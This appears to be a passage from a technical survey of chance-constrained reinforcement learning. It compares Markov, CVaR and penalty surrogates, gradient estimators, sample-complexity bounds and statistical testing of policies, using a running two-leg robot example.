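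The loss can be much larger when costs are predictable. Suppose the probability that a vehicle uses more than 40 litres of fuel must be at most 0.05. The constraint derived from Markov's inequality limits average consumption to 2 litres. A trip that always takes 30 litres never exceeds the budget, but this constraint rules it out because its average is 15 times the limit.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use the same inequality to choose a fixed penalty. A run that exceeds the budget pays $\lambda$ times its total cost, and any other run pays nothing. Let $R_{\max}$ be the best reward without a limit, and $R_0$ the best reward of a policy that never goes over budget. The policy that is optimal under the penalty does at least as well as $R_0$, so its expected penalty is at most $R_{\max}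 - R_0$. Since each penalised run pays more than $\lambda B$,

$$P(C > B) \le \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{\lambda B}.$$

Choosing $\lambda = (R_{\max} - R_0)/(\delta B)$ guarantees the chance constraint. For requirement B this gives $\lambda = (2-1.5)/0.1 = 5$. A damaged robot that goes fast would gain 1 and incur a penalty of 5 on average, so it goes slow, and the policy earns 1.5 with no risk of two units. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The state must include the running total to detect when a run goes over budget, so the method's advantage over the exact program is that the designer can fix the penalty in advance.

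### Limiting the average of the worst runs

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the cost over the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs. An equivalent formula, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, use for a robot's total cost, is

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_u \Big\{ u + \frac{1}{\delta}\, E\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

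The best $u$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins.

A limit of $\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le B$ guarantees the budget chance constraint. To see why, take the minimising $u$, which cannot exceed $B$ because the second term is never negative. If $u < B$, every run over budget has $C - u > B - u$, so

$$u + \frac{(B-u)\,P(C > B)}{\delta} \le \text{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le B,$$

and rearranging gives $P(C > B) \le \delta$. If $u = B$, the second term must be zero, so no run exceeds the budget. Setting $u = 0$ instead of minimising gives $E[C] \le \delta B$, which is Markov's limit. The CVaR limit therefore permits every policy that this limit permits, and usually many more.

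Requirement B limits the average damage over the worst tenth of runs to 1. If at least a tenth of all runs have some damage, every run in the worst tenth has at least one unit, so the average stays at 1 only if no run has two units. The best policy that meets this condition goes fast on leg one, and on leg two only if undamaged, for a reward of 1.5. If fewer than a tenth of runs have damage, the worst tenth includes every damaged run, so expected damage is at most 0.1 and the reward at most 0.2.

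Most of the remaining loss comes from setting the limit at exactly $B$. When costs are whole numbers, any CVaR limit below $B+1$ also guarantees the chance constraint, by the same argument. With a limit of 1.9, the robot earns 1.68, close to the 1.7 it earns under the exact constraint. The choice of limit matters even more when the budget is zero, because $\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le 0$ forbids any positive cost.

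The loss depends on how heavy the cost's tail is. If $P(C > z)$ falls as $z^{-k}$ for large costs, the average cost beyond a high threshold is $k/(k-1)$ times the threshold. For $k = 2$ the factor is 2, so to keep the CVaR within 40 litres, the worst fraction of outcomes must start near 20 litres. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies one-off decisions made before the random outcome is known. It proves that the loss from using CVaR stays bounded however strict the limit becomes, and vanishes for light tails.

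A chance constraint does not limit how far a run exceeds the budget. Suppose that a second hit wrecks an already damaged robot and causes ten units of damage instead of one. The exact policy for requirement B still exceeds the budget with probability 0.10, so it meets the requirement, and its reward is still 1.7. But the average damage over its worst tenth of runs rises from 2 to 11. A CVaR limit of 1.9 would now hold the probability of a wreck to 0.009 and reduce the reward to about 1.52. An owner who cares about the size of the loss may therefore prefer a CVaR limit even when the exact chance constraint is easy to solve.

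Two policies can each meet a CVaR limit while choosing between them at random exceeds it. Suppose one robot goes fast on both legs with probability 0.1 and otherwise goes slow on both. Of its runs, 5 percent have one unit of damage and 2.5 percent have two, so the average over its worst tenth is exactly 1. Another robot always goes fast on leg one and slow on leg two, and every run in its worst tenth has one unit. Both robots meet a limit of 1. If a fair coin decides between the two policies, 28.75 percent of runs have some damage and 1.25 percent have two units. Every run in the worst tenth then has at least one unit, and an eighth of them have two, so the average is 1.125, which exceeds the limit.

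If two policies meet a chance limit, a lottery between them also meets it, because the lottery averages their probabilities. As shown earlier, the probability of two units is 0.025 under the first policy, 0 under the second and 0.0125 under the lottery. For a fixed $u$, the expression inside the minimum averages in the same way. But the best value of $u$ is 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second, and the lottery has to use one value for both.

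This is consistent with the usual description of CVaR as convex. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) calls CVaR the tightest convex conservative approximation of a single chance constraint, a result it credits to Nemirovski and Shapiro and to Rockafellar and Uryasev. That convexity applies to decisions that average the costs themselves, as when an investor puts half of their money into each of two funds, whereas a lottery puts all of the money into one fund chosen by a coin toss.

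To compute a policy, one can fix $u$, which makes the CVaR limit a linear limit on expected cost above $u$, solve the resulting program, and repeat for other values of $u$. If costs are whole numbers, one only needs to try whole values of $u$, because the expression inside the minimum is linear between them. For requirement B, $u = 1$ gives 1.5 and $u = 0$ gives 0.2.

The state must still include the running total. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that policies with the best CVaR generally depend on history, and *Return Capping* (2025) adds the sum of past rewards to the state for this reason. He and colleagues add a budget variable that starts at $u$ and decreases with each cost. If costs are whole numbers, the running total can stop at $u$, because every later unit counts in full. The counter is then no larger than the exact budget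 counter, but usually not much smaller.

*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* points out that when CVaR is estimated from simulated runs and $\delta$ times the number of runs is at most 1, the estimate is just the largest value in the sample and carries no guarantee. For $\delta = 0.01$, this happens with 100 runs or fewer.

### The replacements compared

The table includes two limits that are easy to mistake for safe replacements, the looser one from Chen and colleagues' proof and the one that sets expected damage equal to the budget. "Memory" means what the controller must track besides the original state and the time step.

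| Requirement | Limit | Guarantees the requirement? | Memory | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact reach constraint | Yes | Flag | 1.6 |
| A | Boole: expected number of unsafe steps ≤ 0.55 | Yes | None | 1.1 |
| A | Expected fraction of unsafe steps ≤ 0.55 | No, risk can be 0.75 | None | 2 |
| B | Exact budget chance constraint | Yes | Budget counter | 1.7 |
| B | Markov: expected damage ≤ 0.2 | Yes | None | 0.4 |
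| B | Expected damage ≤ 1 | No, risk can be 0.25 | None | 2 |
| B | Fixed penalty of Jiang and colleagues, λ = 5 | Yes | Running total | 1.5 |
| B | CVaR over the worst tenth ≤ 1 | Yes, and limits the size of overruns | Running total | 1.5 |
| B | CVaR over the worst tenth ≤ 1.9 | Yes, if damage comes in whole units | Running total | 1.68 |

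## Learning a policy when the model is unknown

The linear programs and dynamic programming described above need the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$. When these are unknown, a controller can still learn by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in the real system or a simulator and adjusts its policy based on the results. The policy usually has parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, which the learner moves along an estimated gradient of the expected reward. To respect a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, the learner also needs the gradient of that probability.

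### A gradient from finished runs

Let $Z(\omega)$ be 1 if the trajectory $\omega$ violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. The violation probability is

$$q(\theta) = \sum_\omega P_\theta(\omega)\, Z(\omega), \qquad P_\theta(\omega) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, we can differentiate the logarithm of the product, which is a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish, and what remains is

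$$\nabla q(\theta) = E\Big[ Z \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

The unknown transition probabilities no longer appear in the formula. The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, called the score, points in the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The learner runs the policy, checks whether the run violated the requirement, and if so moves the parameters to make the actions in that run less likely.

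The same formula covers both constraints. For a reach constraint, $Z$ is 1 if the run entered $U$, and for a budget chance constraint, $Z$ is 1 if the total cost exceeded $B$. Mestres and colleagues state the formula for any bounded function of the whole trajectory and trace the method to a 1990 paper by Peter Glynn. The learner needs only a record of the finished run to estimate this gradient, not a flag or a counter.

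This estimate of the derivative is noisy. For example, the independent two-leg robot goes fast on each leg with probability 1/2. The score for the first leg's probability $f_1$ is $1/f_1 = 2$ after a fast leg and $-2$ after a slow one. Under requirement B, only runs with two units of damage count, so on average one run in 16 contributes 2 and the rest contribute nothing. The average contribution is 0.125, which is the correct derivative of $f_1 f_2/4$ with respect to $f_1$, but the standard deviation of a single run's contribution is 0.48.

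In this example the relative error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{(1-q)/(nq)}$, so reducing it to 10 percent takes 1,500 runs. If the probability of a violation were one in a thousand, the same accuracy would take about 100,000 runs for every step of the learning algorithm.

Chen and colleagues use the opposite signal, which is 1 if the run stayed safe throughout. This is also correct, because the scores average to zero. But they point out that a run with even one unsafe step contributes nothing, so the runs give almost no information about how to improve a policy that nearly always fails. When violations are rare, almost every run contributes, but most of the contribution is noise. For the independent robot, the variance is 16 times what it is with the violation signal.

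Both signals are special cases of $Z - b$, with $b = 0$ or $b = 1$. The term $b$, called a baseline, may depend on anything that happened before the action, and it doesn't change the average. Setting $b$ to the violation probability gives a slightly lower variance than either signal here, but it cannot make up for a lack of violations.

### What the flag or the counter adds

For requirement B, the best memoryless policy earns 1.4, compared with 1.7 with a counter, and a learner may not reach even 1.4. Most guarantees for gradient methods cover only convergence to a stationary point (or KKT point), where no small change in the parameters improves the reward, to first order, without breaking the limit. The symmetric memoryless policy is such a point, even though its reward of 1.26 is the lowest possible for a memoryless policy that uses the full permitted risk.

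Giving the counter to the policy as an input removes this trap. The policy then has three parameters: the probabilities of going fast on leg one, on leg two if undamaged, and on leg two if damaged. If the learner adjusts these probabilities directly, the only stationary point is the optimum, where they equal 1, 1 and 0.4. Larger models can still have bad stationary points.

The other benefit is a better signal. Let $Q(s,k,a)$ be the probability that the run ends over budget if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ with counter $k$ and then follows its policy. Averaging $Z$ over everything that happens after the action gives

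$$\nabla q(\theta) = E\Big[ \sum_t Q(s_t,k_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,k_t) \Big].$$

This $Q$ obeys the same kind of step-by-step recursion as the violation probability of a fixed policy, so a learner can fit it from single transitions, using the estimate at the next state as the target. Such a learned value function is called a critic. The method needs the counter because a fast second leg carries a risk of 1/2 for a damaged robot and none for an undamaged one, and without the counter both would be in the same state, Leg 2.

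For the independent robot, going fast on leg one has $Q = 0.125$ and going slow has $Q = 0$. With the exact $Q$, every run that starts fast contributes 0.25, instead of one run in 16 contributing 2. The variance falls by a factor of 15, from 0.234 to 0.016. A learned $Q$ will be somewhat wrong, so using it replaces some of the noise with bias.

Chen and colleagues use this idea for safe sets. Their signal at each step is a flag for "safe so far" multiplied by a learned probability of staying safe from then on. They prove that the summed signals have a lower variance than before, but the proof leaves out the scores. They describe the claim that the gradient itself has a lower variance as an intuition.

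In the lunar lander test, a simulated spacecraft has to land with a 0.95 probability of never exceeding a speed limit. It stays within the speed limit in 84.3 percent of episodes without a constraint, 89.0 percent with a constraint on expected cost, 93.3 percent with the plain indicator gradient, and 95.3 percent with the learned probability, averaged over ten training runs. The last method's results also vary least between training runs, and it loses little reward.

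The constraints reduced reward more in a navigation task from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robots. The learned-probability method was safe in 94.3 percent of runs, compared with 89.4 percent for the expected-cost method and 80.6 percent without a constraint. But both constrained methods earned less than half of the unconstrained reward (6.8 and 5.6, against 14.8). The difference between the two constrained rewards is small compared with their standard deviations, which are about 6.

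### The cost so far as an input to a neural network

A table with an entry for every state and accumulated cost soon becomes too large, but a neural network can take the accumulated cost as one more input. Jiang and colleagues add this input to two standard algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, and soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a randomised policy. Their versions, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, also penalise any run that exceeds the budget.

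The penalty is again $\lambda$ times the run's total cost, applied from the step that crosses the budget onwards. The method divides the penalty at each step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ because the rewards are discounted but the budget is not. Otherwise, a late violation would reduce the learner's discounted return less than an early one.

Their theorem for chance constraints uses a penalty that does not depend on the size of the cost. The crossing step $t$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda(t+1)$ and each later step incurs $\lambda$, so a violating run incurs $\lambda(T+1)$ in total, regardless of when it crosses. This is the single penalty of the earlier sections, spread over the crossing step and the steps after it. The best policy for a given $\lambda$ is also the best policy for some permitted violation probability, but $\lambda$ determines that probability.

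A DQN always picks the same action in a given state, so no penalty makes its risk exactly 0.10, the limit in requirement B. If it stays within that limit, it earns 1.5 instead of 1.7.

Safe DQN also changes $\lambda$ during training. If the highest total cost in the last few episodes is within the budget, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95, down to a fixed minimum, and otherwise leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. This rule considers only whether any recent episode exceeded the budget, so a designer who allows 10 percent of episodes to exceed it would need a rule based on the measured frequency.

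Jiang and colleagues report that their algorithms beat leading methods on several benchmark problems in expected reward, keeping to the constraint, or both. They attribute this to using the exact cost so far, whereas the earlier methods estimate past or future costs to turn the limit on a whole run into limits on single decisions.

Among newer methods, Lu and Yi's keeps the budget as an input but trains a randomised policy against a chosen violation probability, and tests the policy on new runs before accepting it. The method of Mestres and colleagues removes the penalty weight.

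### Steps that keep to the limit

Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected reward and $g(\theta) = q(\theta) - \delta$ the excess of the violation probability over the limit. An ordinary learner moves along $\nabla R$. In the method of Mestres and colleagues, called RSGF-RL, the learner looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to $\nabla R$ that keeps the risk under control. It solves

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12 \|\xi - \nabla R\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha\, g + \nabla g \cdot \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

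and then changes $\theta$ to $\theta + h\,\xi$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $h$ is the step size. If the policy is within the limit, $g$ is negative and the step may use up part of the slack. If it is over the limit, $g$ is positive and the step has to reduce the risk. The quadratic term allows for the error of treating $g$ as linear. The solution has a closed form, because the allowed directions form a ball.

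With exact gradients and a small enough step, the new policy satisfies

$$g(\theta_{\text{new}}) \le (1 - \alpha h)\, g(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

so a policy within the limit stays there, and the excess of an unsafe one shrinks at every step. Suppose the memoryless two-leg robot starts with $f_1 = f_2 = 0.5$, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $h = 0.5$. The reward gradient is $(1,1)$, but the method moves along $(0.105, 0.105)$. Both probabilities rise to 0.553 and the risk of two units of damage rises from 0.0625 to 0.076, still below 0.10. Further steps approach the limit without crossing it. They also lead to the symmetric point with a reward of 1.26, since keeping to the limit does nothing to avoid bad stationary points.

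When the learner estimates $g$ and the gradients from runs, the guarantee has a margin of error. If the first policy is within the limit, with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a fixed amount. This amount consists of the bias of the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. Tightening the limit in advance by that amount restores the original guarantee.

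Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone in simulation and transferred them to the real robots without further training. They combined their constrained step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The learner takes the PPO step if it satisfies the constraint, and the constrained step otherwise.

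The walking humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, stay nearly upright and keep its centre of pressure within its feet. In other tasks it had to squat without dropping below 0.4 m, or crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m. The drone flew to a target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards the drone.

In the training curves for walking, the method produced far fewer unsafe episodes than plain PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. The squatting experiments compared it with three further alternatives over five training runs. It was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method for expected-cost limits, and it was safer than PPO with an adjustable penalty at nearly the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight,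 which differs widely from task to task. For the drone, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable. On hardware, the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

These tests do not show that a robot can learn from the indicator. Mestres and colleagues found that the indicator tended to stall learning, perhaps because it is so rarely informative, and trained on a smoothed discounted cost instead. This cost is high in unsafe states and rises gradually as a safe state nears the boundary. Without discounting, keeping this cost within its limit would guarantee, by Boole's inequality, that the probability limit is also met.

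Discounting weakens the guarantee and makes it vacuous for episodes this long. A ten-second humanoid episode has 500 decisions. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the probability of a violation is about 30 times $\delta$, or 3, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1. The hardware runs are demonstrations without a count of failures, so they cannot be used to estimate this probability either.

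Mestres and colleagues list further gaps between theory and practice. The experiments did not satisfy the conditions on the step size and the number of runs, nobody has tight bounds on the bias of PPO-style estimates, and the crawling limit changed during training. The required number of runs is impractically large because it grows with the number of policy parameters, and the squatting network has over 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate lies between $-1$ and $1$, keeping the sampling error within 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence would take about 67 billion runs per update, whereas the experiment used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

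### Few samples, hard planning

A learner can also estimate the transition probabilities first and then plan. Lu and Yi analyse this approach for budget chance constraints with discounted costs. Their learner knows the costs and rewards and has a simulator that can sample next states for any state and action.

The counter follows a known rule, so only the next original state is unknown in a move from $(s,k)$, and its distribution does not depend on $k$. A learner can therefore use the samples for one pair $(s,a)$ at every counter value and time step, and for every policy. For the two-leg robot, only the damage probabilities of a fast leg are unknown, and the owner can estimate them from the same trials whether the budget is zero units or one.

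From the samples, the learner builds for each pair a set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions that are statistically compatible with the data. It then computes the violation probability of a deterministic policy backwards, always assuming the worst distribution in the set:

$$\bar q_t(s,b) = \max_{p \in \mathcal C_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \bar q_{t+1}(s',b'), \qquad a = \pi_t(s,b),$$

where $b$ is the remaining budget and $b'$ is what remains after paying for $a$. If the sets contain the true distributions, $\bar q$ never underestimates the risk of any policy. This includes a policy that the learner chose because it looked good on the data. Judging each policy by its own test runs would not give this protection cheaply, because the number of policies is exponential and some unsafe ones will look safe by luck.

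Suppose the owner estimates from about 400 trials per leg that the damage probability of a fast leg is between 0.45 and 0.55. To meet requirement B even if the probability is 0.55, a damaged robot may go fast on leg two with probability at most $0.10/0.55^2 = 0.33$, instead of 0.4. If the true value is 0.5, the risk is 0.083 and the reward is 1.665, so uncertainty about the model reduces the reward by 0.035.

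The number of samples that Lu and Yi need for each pair $(s,a)$ is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$n \approx \frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{L}{\rho^2}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $\rho$ is a safety margin. With high probability, the returned policy meets the original limit $\delta$. Its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy whose violation probability is at most $\delta - \rho$ (after conservative rounding of the budget), plus any error of the planner.

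Both terms come from the same error estimate. With $n$ samples per state-action pair, errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over a run of about $L$ steps, so the probability of any event along the run is wrong by at most about $\sqrt{L/n}$. Keeping this error below $\rho$ gives the second term. The discounted reward can be as large as $L$, so its error can be about $L$ times as large, which gives the first term.

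A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do much better in general. Lu and Yi construct models in which every state has one slightly safer action. That action fails with probability about $(1-\gamma)/4$ per step, and the others have a failure probability higher by an amount proportional to $(1-\gamma)\rho$. Telling these actions apart takes on the order of $L/\rho^2$ samples per action.

The first term is the number of samples needed to learn a good policy without any constraint, and the second is the number added by the chance constraint. For $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the terms are 800,000 and 200,000 samples per pair, ignoring constant factors, so the constraint adds a quarter. The bound does not depend on the number of budget levels.

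The cost budget does affect planning. The tables have an entry for every budget level, and finding the best deterministic policy is hard even when the model is known. Lu and Yi prove this with a model that has no randomness. The controller visits one state for each item in a knapsack problem and chooses whether to take the item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. If the transitions are known to be deterministic, one sample per state and action is enough to learn this model, but planning in it is NP-hard.

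The sample bound therefore assumes a planning oracle, a solver that returns a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the pessimistic test. It also assumes that each action can lead to at most a fixed number of next states. An owner who accepts randomised actions could use the linear program and a rounded counter to plan on the estimated model, but the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

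In the main experiment, a 48 MWh battery relieves overloaded lines in a standard 14-node test network. The model has 5 actions and 176 states, each combining the battery's charge, the time of day and the demand. The probability that the discounted severity of overloads exceeds 0.30 must be at most 0.15. The learner chooses among only 145 simple rules, so the planner avoids the hard planning problem by checking them all. These rules depend only on the current state, so the experiment tests the pessimistic bound rather than the value of reacting to the remaining budget. The comparison method uses Markov's inequality to limit the expected cost and may choose between rules at random.

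| Samples per state and action | Chance constraint: trials that return a policy | Chance constraint: trials that find the best rule | Expected-cost limit: trials that return a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 60 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| 1,500 | 59 of 60 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| 4,000 | 60 of 60 | 52 | 0 of 60 |
| 5,000 | 60 of 60 | 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 20,000 | 60 of 60 | 60 | 60 of 60 |

In these and the other trials, all 599 policies returned under the chance constraint satisfied it. The gain in reward was tiny, however. The best rule earns 4.464, while the best rule the expected-cost limit allows earns 4.455, even with a perfect model. The chance-constrained learner had a clearer advantage here in sampling, since it needed far fewer samples to certify any policy at all.

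A second test shows a larger gain. The system passes through eight states, and in each the controller chooses between a safe action and a higher-reward action that is more likely to lead to a bad state. With 8 million samples for each of the 16 state-action pairs, the chance-constrained learner collected an average reward of 4.400, compared with 3.908 for the expected-cost learner. The limit is on a discounted cost, but it is in effect a constraint on reaching the bad state by step 13, because the cost is incurred only once, in that state, and exceeds the budget only if the visit happens by then.

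Lu and Yi also tried their policy-gradient method on this problem, without estimating a model. The method used 168 million training runs, more than the 128 million single transitions the model-based learner used. The accepted policy earned 4.295 with a violation probability of 0.126, within the limit of 0.13. The best randomised policy they found using the true model earns 4.510. For a problem this small, estimating the model used data more efficiently.

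### Safe during training or only afterwards

When learning takes place on real equipment, the constraints matter for the policies tried during learning as well as for the final policy. Methods differ in which of these policies their theorems cover.

| Method | Policies tried during training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty adjusted after each run | Within the limit on average over all updates | No guarantee for any single policy |
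| Constrained gradient steps | Each within the limit plus a margin, with high probability | Some policy along the way is close to a stationary point |
| Estimated model with pessimistic planning | None | Within the limit and nearly optimal, with high probability |
| Policy gradient with a final test | None | Within the limit with high probability, if it passes the test |
| Fixed penalty on the running total | None | Within the limit if the penalty is large enough and the learner finds the optimum |

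The first row is the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which raises the penalty after each unsafe run and lowers it slightly after each safe one. With a required safety of 0.95, an unsafe run raises the penalty by 19 times as much as a safe run lowers it, so the changes cancel out when one run in 20 is unsafe. Their theorem assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty before changing the penalty.

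An average over updates can satisfy a constraint even when some of the policies violate it. For requirement B, such a learner could always go fast in 40 percent of the updates and go slow when damaged in the rest. The average risk is then exactly 0.10, but if training stops while the policy is to always go fast, the owner is left with a risk of 0.25. The owner can achieve the average risk by storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each run, which gives the optimal lottery.

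Accidents can still happen during training, even under the stronger guarantee in the second row. The guarantee limits each policy's probability of violation, but training runs many policies many times. With a limit of 0.1 and 4,096 episodes per update, about 410 episodes per update may violate the requirement even if every policy stays within the limit. The chance that the guarantee fails at some point can also grow in proportion to the number of updates.

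The model-based method of Lu and Yi must sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The battery experiment took 5,000 samples for each of 880 state-action pairs, or 4.4 million transitions, many of them with overloaded lines. Such sampling is acceptable only in a simulator, and the guarantee holds for the real network only as far as the simulator's transition probabilities match the network's.

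## Checking a finished policy and what it does with permitted failures

Whether a policy comes from a linear program, a penalty search or a learner, the designer can check it by simulating many runs and counting those that violate the limit.

### How many runs a limit needs

Suppose the limit is $\delta$ and $n$ independent runs contain no violation. If the true probability of a violation were above $\delta$, a clean record like this would have a probability below $(1-\delta)^n$. The record supports the limit at 95 percent confidence if that number is at most 0.05, so

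$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\delta)}.$$

A limit of 1 percent needs 299 clean runs, and a limit of 0.1 percent needs 2,995. For a small limit $\delta$, the number is about $3/\delta$. Requirement B, with its limit of 0.10, needs 29.

Reach constraints and budget constraints need the same number of simulation runs, because each run either violates the requirement or does not. To test a budget, the simulator only has to add up the costs within each run. A budget of 40,000 millilitres therefore needs no more runs than a budget of zero, although its counter makes the planning model 20,000 times as large as a flag would.

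If $k$ of the $n$ runs violate the requirement, the designer can use the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson. The upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The table shows how many runs are needed to bring this bound down to the limit. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true risk of 0.5 percent passes the test for a 1 percent limit.

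| Violations allowed | Runs for a limit of 10% | Runs for a limit of 1% | Chance of passing at a true risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 | 57% |

A policy that uses up the whole limit, as the optimal policies for requirements A and B do, passes such a test at most 5 percent of the time. The designer therefore has to plan with a stricter limit than the test uses. Planning for requirement B with a limit of 0.05 lowers the reward from 1.7 to 1.6.

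*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson method and warns against several common alternatives. One of these, the textbook interval, adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, and it contains the true probability less often than its stated confidence level. Its width is zero after a test with no violations, so ten clean runs would seem to show that the risk is zero. The paper's version of Clopper-Pearson splits the permitted error between the two ends of the interval, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 1 percent limit from 299 to 368. A designer who only needs an upper bound can use the smaller number.

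The designer also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees a violation, extends the test to 473 runs in the hope of seeing no more, and after a second violation extends it again to 628. Each stage uses a correct number from the table, but a policy with a risk of 1 percent now passes with probability 9.3 percent instead of 5 percent. Budde and colleagues found that of ten tools that choose the number of runs themselves when estimating a probability, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. Trying many policies causes a similar problem. If a designer tests 20 policies that are all slightly over the limit, about one will pass by luck. Dividing the 5 percent among the 20 tests solves this, but each policy then needs 597 runs without a violation to pass at a 1 percent limit.

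Estimating a single risk to within one percentage point takes 9,701 runs, whatever the true risk is. An owner who has not yet chosen a budget can use 18,445 runs and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error for every possible budget at once.

### What a simulation leaves open

These modest numbers are consistent with the PP-hardness of computing a budget probability exactly, because the test can leave close cases undecided. In Budde and colleagues' version, the test returns "yes" if the whole interval is below the threshold, "no" if it is above, and "unknown" otherwise. Near the middle of the probability range, the number of runs needed for a definite answer grows as $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. A single subset of 60 charges can make a difference of less than $10^{-18}$, which would take about $10^{36}$ runs to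 detect.

Testing is also impractical for very small limits on the probability of failure. Confirming a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and a test of ordinary size may never produce a failure that requires a rare combination of events. If the augmented model fits in memory, working backwards through it gives even tiny probabilities exactly, but only for that model.

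More runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. The 299 runs test the policy on the simulator's transition probabilities and starting states, and a real robot with worn brakes has others. When the only error comes from replacing a continuous model with a grid, Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability of staying safe falls by at most about

$$N\,h\,V\,\Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $V$ the volume of the safe set and $\Delta$ the diameter of a grid cell. The constant $h$ measures how quickly the transition density changes with the state. Halving the cells halves the bound, but in a model with $m$ dimensions it multiplies their number by $2^m$. For the simulated vehicle in their own experiments the bound comes to several thousand, which says nothing about a probability. Simulating the continuous model, as they did with 1,000 runs per policy, is far more informative.

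### After the first violation

A policy can pass the test and still behave in ways its owner would reject. The optimal policy for requirement A goes fast on leg two with probability 0.2 if the robot is undamaged, and always if it is damaged, because a damaged robot cannot break the requirement again. The owner probably wanted less damage, but this policy makes the robot less careful once it is damaged.

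The fishery example of Schmid and colleagues (2023) shows the same behaviour in a larger model. At each step about a fifth of the fish die naturally, new fish join the stock, and the controller sets the fishing effort between 0 and 1. Mortality, recruitment and catch vary at random, and recruitment falls when the stock is small. The exact policy catches 130.13 units with a 75 percent chance of keeping the stock at 13 units or more. A policy penalised at every unsafe step catches 121.69 units with the same chance, and causes the stock to collapse near the end.

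The exact policy fishes harder early on, and when a collapse looks likely it fishes for whatever remains. Counting collapses cannot distinguish the two policies, because a quarter of the runs collapse under each. For anyone who depends on the fishery halfway through, the timing matters more than the 7 percent difference in catch.

Schmid and colleagues write that such policies may be "controversial" for many applications. The problem is defined by averages alone, taken over many runs from the same starting state, so the controller fails on purpose in some runs if that improves the average. They think the problem suits systems that run repeatedly, return to the starting state after every run, and for which the constraint no longer matters once it is broken. A delivery robot with a repair shop at the depot might qualify, but a real fishery does not, because it does not start again with a full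 stock after 100 steps.

Budget constraints have the same weakness, since a run that is already over budget can incur more cost without affecting the probability of an overrun. If the running example has a third leg and keeps the limit of 0.10 on the probability of more than one unit of damage, the optimal policy earns 2.05. The robot acts as before on the first two legs. On the third, it goes fast if it has no damage, slow if it has one unit, and fast again if it has two.

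In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro study investors who must limit their value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given small probability. This limit is a budget chance constraint on money. They find that such investors often take more exposure to risky assets than investors without the limit, so they lose more when losses occur. In their model of the whole market, these investors also make share prices more volatile when the market is down.

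### Risk seen from later states

A limit set at the start also says little about the risk that a run faces later. The overall probability of failure is an average over everything that might have happened by a given step. Under a limit of 1 percent, a situation that arises in one run in a hundred may therefore lead to certain failure, provided that the other runs carry no risk. The limit only restricts how often such situations arise. If a run ever reaches a point from which it fails with probability at least $c$, then at least a fraction $c$ of such runs fail, so

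$$P(\text{ever facing a risk of at least } c) \le \frac{\delta}{c}.$$

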